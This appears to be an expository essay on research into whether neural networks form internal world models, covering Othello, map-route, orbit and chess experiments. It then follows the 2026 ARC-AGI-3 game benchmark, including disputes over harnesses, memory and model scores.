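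Unlike children who over-imitate, who copy an act that does nothing, the driving network in the example copies a useful act on the wrong occasions. No test on recordings will reveal this. An experimenter has to break the connection between the light and the driver's foot, for instance by switching the light on and off at random. De Haan and colleagues did something similar by training one network to work with any selection of its inputs, letting it play with different selections, and favouring those that earned more reward. In the two simplest tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts.

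*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common version of the problem, in which the misleading cue is the expert's previous action. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes another, in which a network wrongly treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose a network is trained on recordings of a guide who knows which of two doors hides food. When the guide chooses the left door, that is good evidence that the food is there. If the network later picks the left door at random, it may still act as if the food must be there.

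### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player has to know the discs' current colours to tell which moves are legal, but a list of past moves does not include them.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on such lists. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and represented each square by an arbitrary symbol. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

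To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on random games, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it was not looking up stored games.

They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activity. A linear probe got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. A more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the version trained on random games, but about 25 per cent wrong in an untrained network. A complex probe may be computing the board itself instead of reading it from the network, although its poor results on the untrained network make this less likely. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later study of the same network, made it less likely still. According to *Agentic Large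 Language Models* (2026), the study showed that a linear probe can read the board if it labels the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white.

Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal representation of the board. They gave the network a partial game, changed its activity until the probe's reading for one square changed, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in several layers because later layers could undo it. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, whereas its original predictions would have contained 2.68. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions. The impossible positions are especially good evidence because the network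 could not have learned the legal moves for them from its games.

The network therefore uses something like a board to decide which moves are legal. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inside of networks often count any representation from which they can reconstruct the current state as a world model. This is a weaker requirement than predicting what follows from each act, but the Othello network comes close to meeting the stronger one too, since an observer can add a move to the list and read the new board from the network's representation. However, the network was not trained to win, and these experiments provide no evidence that it compares the results of different moves before choosing one.

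### Near-perfect directions from an incoherent map

A network can nearly always choose a legal next step and still have learned very little. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

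Vafa and colleagues then trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections.

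In a stricter test, the researchers compared how a network continued two different routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The network failed if any of 30 sampled continuations was acceptable after one route but contained a turn it gave a probability below 1 per cent after the other. To test how the networks handled detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

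| Routes in training | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Same continuations accepted | Valid trips without detours | Valid trips with 10% detours | Valid trips with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, so that measure could not have predicted which of them would cope with detours. They probably differed on detours because shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks contain many wrong turns.

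Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. When different sequences of moves led to the same board, the network trained on random games accepted the same continuations for 98 per cent of boards, while the network trained on championship games did so for almost none. With 10 per cent of its moves replaced, the championship network completed only 5 per cent of games legally. Experts avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so training a network to copy them does little to make it distinguish between the two.

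Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A network with the right map might still make occasional errors, so as a control they drew a map from true routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

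This control rules out random errors, but not systematic ones. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside the network trained on random walks, so the map drawn from that network's routes was a false negative. The paper argues that a map drawn from routes cannot show whether a network's internal map is wrong or the network loses track of its position on an accurate one. The finding doesn't extend to the two networks trained on shortest routes, which failed far more badly.

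The results depend on the training task as well as the routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network also trained to predict its own next internal state accepted the same continuations 71 per cent of the time. It also handled detours better than networks trained with the other methods compared.

### Giving the network a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed testing what a network has learned by teaching it something new. If the network has learned to represent Othello boards, it should generalise a new fact about one board to every sequence of moves that leads to that board. They call the test an inductive bias probe, because "inductive bias" is the term for a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the network's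 internal activity.

1. The experimenter gives every board a random label, 0 or 1. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
2. A copy of the network trains briefly on 100 labelled sequences.
3. The copy then predicts labels for other sequences.
4. The experimenter repeats this with fresh copies and new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. One score measures how consistently the copies give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board. A second measures how far they treat different boards differently. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

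The experimenter needs both scores because a network that gives every sequence the same label would get a perfect score on the first. The labels are random, so a new board has no correct label, and only the pattern across many copies matters.

An Othello network's top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. After brief further training, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A network of the same design with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same brief training. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise according to the state of the board.

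But the network had learned something useful about boards. When Vafa and colleagues trained both networks to identify which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned Othello was right 96 per cent of the time, while the other was right 75 per cent of the time. The sequences in the main test were also unusually hard to tell apart, because they all came from openings that used the same ten moves in different orders.

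The errors suggest that the network had instead learned mainly which moves were legal, since it was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the whole board, and the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it keep track of discs that do not affect them.

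### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa and colleagues used the same approach to test whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

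where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that represents masses and distances should be able to learn to report this force from a few examples. But after training on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. In five samples, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance at all.

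As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the method can work when a learner has the right information. The five odd formulas are weaker evidence for their suggestion that the network applied five different laws, because a program that searches for formulas will return one even when the answers follow no simple law.

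They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and the force on it at 10 of 450 points, and asked them to predict the force at the other points. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in these models' training text, but the models were not told that the numbers were forces.

### From Kepler to Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set up its training. Liu's team made three changes to that setup.

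The first change was to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network started training with no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. A network without a good record of positions can hardly calculate distances, so they supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

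But this caused small errors in the predicted positions to accumulate until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors.

The third change was to how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two. For a short time step Δ*t*,

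next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*(Δ*t*)²

where *a* is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues trained some networks that could see only two positions and others that could see up to 100, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of information.

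| Positions visible | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *R*² ≈ 0.999 | *R*² ≈ 0.9 |
| 100 | *R*² ≈ 0.9 | *R*² ≈ 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly. With 100, it represented the shape of the orbit, as if it had fitted an ellipse to the past path and continued along it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, before anyone could explain them by a force.

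The reply shows that the 2025 result concerned one way of training a network, and does not establish that networks of this type cannot learn about forces. It also shows that a network without Newton's model may have another, such as Kepler's ellipses, which predict planetary motion well. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two, so anyone choosing between them by their predictions would have picked the one that represented forces less well. An inductive bias probe compares a network with a model the researcher specified, so a poor score does not mean that the network has no model.

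However, Liu and colleagues used a simpler world. Each system had one planet, and the sun's pull followed the same rule in every system, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe on their networks, and linear probes alone do not show that the networks used the force. We also do not know whether the original network had fitted ellipses, because its record of positions was so poor.

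An experimenter could help to distinguish the two models by knocking a simulated planet off course and having the network predict its next positions. A network that calculates the sun's pull from the latest positions should predict correctly once it has two positions from after the knock, whereas one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions should go wrong, because most of those positions belong to the old orbit.

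### Searching for an illegal move in chess

The taxi detours were mostly random. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, instead searched for situations in which a network would break the rules. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and called a network sound if it would never choose an illegal move after any legal sequence. A single illegal move therefore proves that a network is not sound.

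In Balogh and Jelasity's strongest method, a program plays White against the network, which plays Black. Before each move, the program checks how probable an illegal reply would be after each of its legal moves, then plays the move that makes an illegal reply most probable. They repeated this from 1,000 openings for each network.

None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, but one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 per cent of its games against this opponent.

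A network trained on 16 million games between people did much better in games that started from openings in its training data, making an illegal move in fewer than two in five. When games started with 60 random legal moves instead, it made an illegal move in 86 per cent of them. It had apparently learned the rules mainly for the kinds of position that people reach, much as the championship Othello network had. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess are the same in longer games.

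These results show that the networks had not learned the rules in a form that works in all cases. They are weaker evidence about whether the networks represent a board at all, since an agent may have a fairly good model that fails in unusual positions. A person playing chess from only a list of moves would probably also make an illegal move eventually, particularly against an opponent trying to cause one.

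Balogh and Jelasity therefore also used probes to read the board. They chose White's moves to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, but this was a poor way to produce illegal moves. When the networks trained on large collections did make an illegal move, it was usually illegal on the decoded board too, so the information needed to reject it was present but the network did not use it. This seems to conflict with the Othello experiments in which changing the internal board changed the moves. But Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, and a network may have finished using its board by then. To find out, they would have to alter the board in earlier layers, as Li and colleagues did, and see whether the moves change.

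## Language models in unknown games: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested had learned from records of past games. A person playing an unfamiliar video game has no such record and has to learn by pressing keys to see what they do. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games for testing whether AI systems can learn this way too.

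### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes 135 games. Each appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a square or undo the last move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to learn by playing what the keys do and what completes a level.

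The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This removes the kind of cue that probably led the language model in Arghal and colleagues' grid to fetch a useless key. The designers also tested the games with a program that chose its actions at random, and required it to fail at every level after the first, even in a million steps.

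Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, nevertheless reports that all 25 of the foundation's public games can be exploited by trivial strategies, such as repeating a single action, and concludes that only the private games can test exploration. The foundation does not use the public games for official scores, partly because developers can study them. It tests companies' models on 55 other games, which it calls semi-private.

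Ten members of the public tried each game once, without training. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games rests on this rule and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

### What counting actions adds

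The score for a level depends on the number of actions the model takes, *a*, and the number a human tester took, *h*:

score = (*h*/*a*)²

If the person took 10 actions and the model takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 per cent. The foundation takes *h*, the person's number of actions, from a tester near the middle of those who finished the level, for example the third best of five. A model can earn slightly more than full marks for a level by using fewer actions than that tester, and it gets nothing for a level it does not finish. Later levels count for more. The time a model spends thinking does not affect its score.

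In official runs, the foundation also stops a model once it has used about five times the human number of actions. The model in the example would therefore be cut off after about 50 actions and score zero.

An early version of the test in 2025 shows why the foundation counts actions. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the organisers ranked entries by the number of levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An entry could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The winner used a network that learned which actions changed the picture, and the runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both searched for a winning combination by trying as many possibilities as they could. Counting successes does not distinguish this kind of search from working out what the keys do, just as most of Thorndike's cats got out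 of their boxes eventually, whatever they had learned. Counting actions lowers the score of an entry that searches blindly. ARC-AGI-3 counts them from the first one, whereas WorldTest lets an agent explore freely first.

A model may need few actions because it learns quickly, or because it has practised on similar games and already knows what they tend to require. The action count alone cannot distinguish the two. People could also do better than the human baseline, since the foundation paid its testers a bonus for each game they solved, however many actions they took.

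Middling scores are ambiguous too. Suppose a game has five levels, which count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. A model that completes all five with twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent. A model that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20 per cent. The two scores are close, even though the first model learned the whole game slowly and the second failed to learn most of it.

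### Below 1 per cent in March

At launch, the leading models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored between 0 and 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation originally compared models with the second-best tester. By April it had adopted the less demanding baseline described above, on which the same four models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

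To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that passes it each picture, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. A harness may also provide tools and organise the model's planning, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the test does not specify these choices. Memory is especially important because playing does not change the model's weights, so anything the model learns about a game has to be in the text or other information that the harness carries from one move to the next.

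For the official scores, the foundation used a plain harness, telling the model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to reply. The foundation argued that scores from an elaborate harness would partly measure the intelligence of the people who built it.

Its main evidence came from a harness built at Duke University, which let a model write short programs to search its record of past moves. In a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0 per cent either way.

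According to the technical report, the harness's designers worked with three games, and neither TR87 nor BP35 was among them. The Decoder nevertheless calls TR87 a known game and BP35 an unfamiliar one, and the foundation concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over from games their designers have seen to games they have not. If both games were new to the designers, the harness transferred well to one new game and did not help with the other.

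This supports two narrower conclusions. Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the pictures and choose effective moves in TR87, so a lack of those abilities does not explain its first score of 0 there. A system's success in one unfamiliar game is also poor evidence of how it will do in the next.

### Effects noticed but not joined together

The next models did little better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. The foundation compared the moves in 160 of their runs with the reasoning the models wrote as they played. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's findings.

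The most common problem was that a language model noticed what individual actions did but did not combine these effects into a model of the game. In one game, the player has to reproduce a picture using a container of paint. Opus 4.7 had noted by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured the paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the container to the right position before pouring. It had act-outcome knowledge about each key but could not use it to reach the goal.

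The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. Because there seemed to be bricks at the top of the screen in one game, GPT-5.5 decided it might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then spent its actions on the wrong mechanics.

Sometimes a model won a level with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, on the theory that a click would teleport its character. The game was about matching and pushing shapes, but the level was so simple that the wrong theory still led to the goal. Opus 4.7 treated this success as confirmation. On the second level, which in effect served as a transfer test, it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

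Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong rule and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 more often produced the right idea but did not act on it. In a game with mirrored movements, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring correctly, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

These examples do not show how often each error occurred, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its moves. In the teleporting case, though, the model's clicks on the second level match its stated theory. A more serious doubt about the analysis emerged in July, when OpenAI examined what its models could remember during play.

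### A model that lost its reasoning after every move

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent on 9 July, a record set by Sol, the largest of its three versions. OpenAI still found the score puzzlingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted this reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

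OpenAI ran the model again with two changes. The new harness kept the model's private reasoning, and it summarised long records (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Both runs used the same model and the same games, so the difference cannot come from the model's training. The low score was partly a false negative, because without its earlier reasoning the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. Its main comparison also changed both settings at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Memory was not the whole problem, because 38.3 per cent is still below the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimated for the average tester.

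If the harness also discarded GPT-5.5's reasoning after each move, some of that model's errors need re-examining, because a model that loses its reasoning might well notice two effects and fail to connect them. It is less clear whether this applies to Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that part of the dispute is whether the foundation ran OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already in Anthropic's interface.

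Chollet replied that a harness should not be made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He accepted that differences in companies' settings might make comparisons between their models less equal, but thought this tolerable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent cannot be fairly compared with the 30.2 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because OpenAI's figure came from the public games, which are easier. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones.

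### Opus 5 and practice on similar games

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July with the official harness. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 1.5 per cent, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The foundation attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. It observed Opus 5 translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before.

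The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises another possibility, that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-3's without using the test's own games. Anthropic could have done this because it developed the model after the test's format became public. There is no direct evidence that it did, but the foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier tests, which used coloured-grid puzzles with a digit for each colour. When the foundation gave these puzzles to Google's Gemini 3, the model named the correct colour for a digit in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't specified which digit meant which colour.

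Guanghan Ning could check for practice effects using Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. If Opus 5 had become generally better at learning unfamiliar games, it should have improved on Witness too. It did, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although the Fable models scored only around 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

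Results on individual games were consistent with prior practice. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have inferred them from the game's appearance and what it already knew rather than by trial and error. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad result on one unusual game could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller.

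The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3 squares its ratio, so a model that halves the number of actions it needs for a level quadruples its score there. The same improvement in learning could produce a much larger gain on one test than on another. Witness therefore gives some reason to suspect that Opus 5 practised on the genre, but it cannot show what the model trained on.

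### From September to December

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model keeps, and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records. The adapter does much the same as the two settings that OpenAI recommended in July.

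In December, the foundation announced the results of its annual competition. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a provider adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. ARC Prize confirms the first figure in its list of scores, where the entry for GPT-6.2 is dated 17 November. The list does not give the harness, but its score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches Faisal's adapter score. Its 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably also an adapter score, since Faisal reports 81.2 per cent for that model with the Standard harness.

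| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

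The models made real progress with both harnesses, but Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

Users can choose how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra does before each reply. With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. With the adapter, the score was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent at every level from medium upwards. These results suggest how much the Standard harness was lowering the model's score. Longer thinking may partly make up for lost memory by letting the model work out again what it had worked out earlier. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer moves.

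### Rules learned in the game and rules brought to it

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence that it had learned what its actions did. It could hardly have solved the later levels by chance, since random play fails at them even in a million steps. Habit is also an unlikely explanation, because each level presents a new arrangement, so the model cannot repeat a rewarded sequence twenty times, as Thorndike's cats could. To solve a new level quickly, it has to predict, at least roughly, what each action will do.

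It is less certain how much of this the model learned by trial. A player that has seen many puzzle games may need only a few moves to recognise which familiar rules apply. People also bring experience of games, and finding out which rules apply is still a kind of learning. But it is a narrower ability than working out unfamiliar rules, and only the broader ability would justify calling the model a general learner.

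The winning competition entry scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to Faisal. This is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the Standard harness, but the two systems were tested on different sets of private games, so the scores are not directly comparable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on computing power. If a system designed for these games can do this well, a high score alone does not show that a system can learn other kinds of task.

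Games of a different genre would test generality better. Witness was a step in this direction, but it too consists of interactive puzzles. After the model's training had ended, an experimenter could write games that are not played on a grid or that depend on other kinds of rule. A general learner should still need few actions in these games, far fewer than a model that had mainly practised on grid puzzles.

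Even then, outsiders could only guess what the model had practised. Someone who controls the training could avoid guessing by training only one of two copies of a model on puzzle games, much as Schulz did with his twin models. If the trained copy improved on ARC-AGI-3 but not on other kinds of game, practice on the genre would explain the gain. If it improved equally on both, it would have learned something more general about how to explore.

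Fair comparisons between models, or between models and people, also require similar access to memory. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Standard harness puts models at a disadvantage against them. Provider adapters remove much of this disadvantage, but each company's adapter may preserve different information. Experimenters could instead give every model a complete record of its own observations, moves and written reasoning, and the same way to search it.

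None of these controls shows whether a model uses the rules it writes down. GPT-6 Astra expressed the mechanics of games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. This looks like a world model, but the model might have chosen its moves in some other way and written down the rules afterwards.

With the Standard harness, an experimenter could test this directly, because the notes the model carries forward are ordinary text. Suppose the model has written that one key turns a container and another pours paint. The experimenter could swap the two keys in the notes, leave the game unchanged and watch the next move. A model that relies on its notes should press the wrong key, at least until it sees the result.
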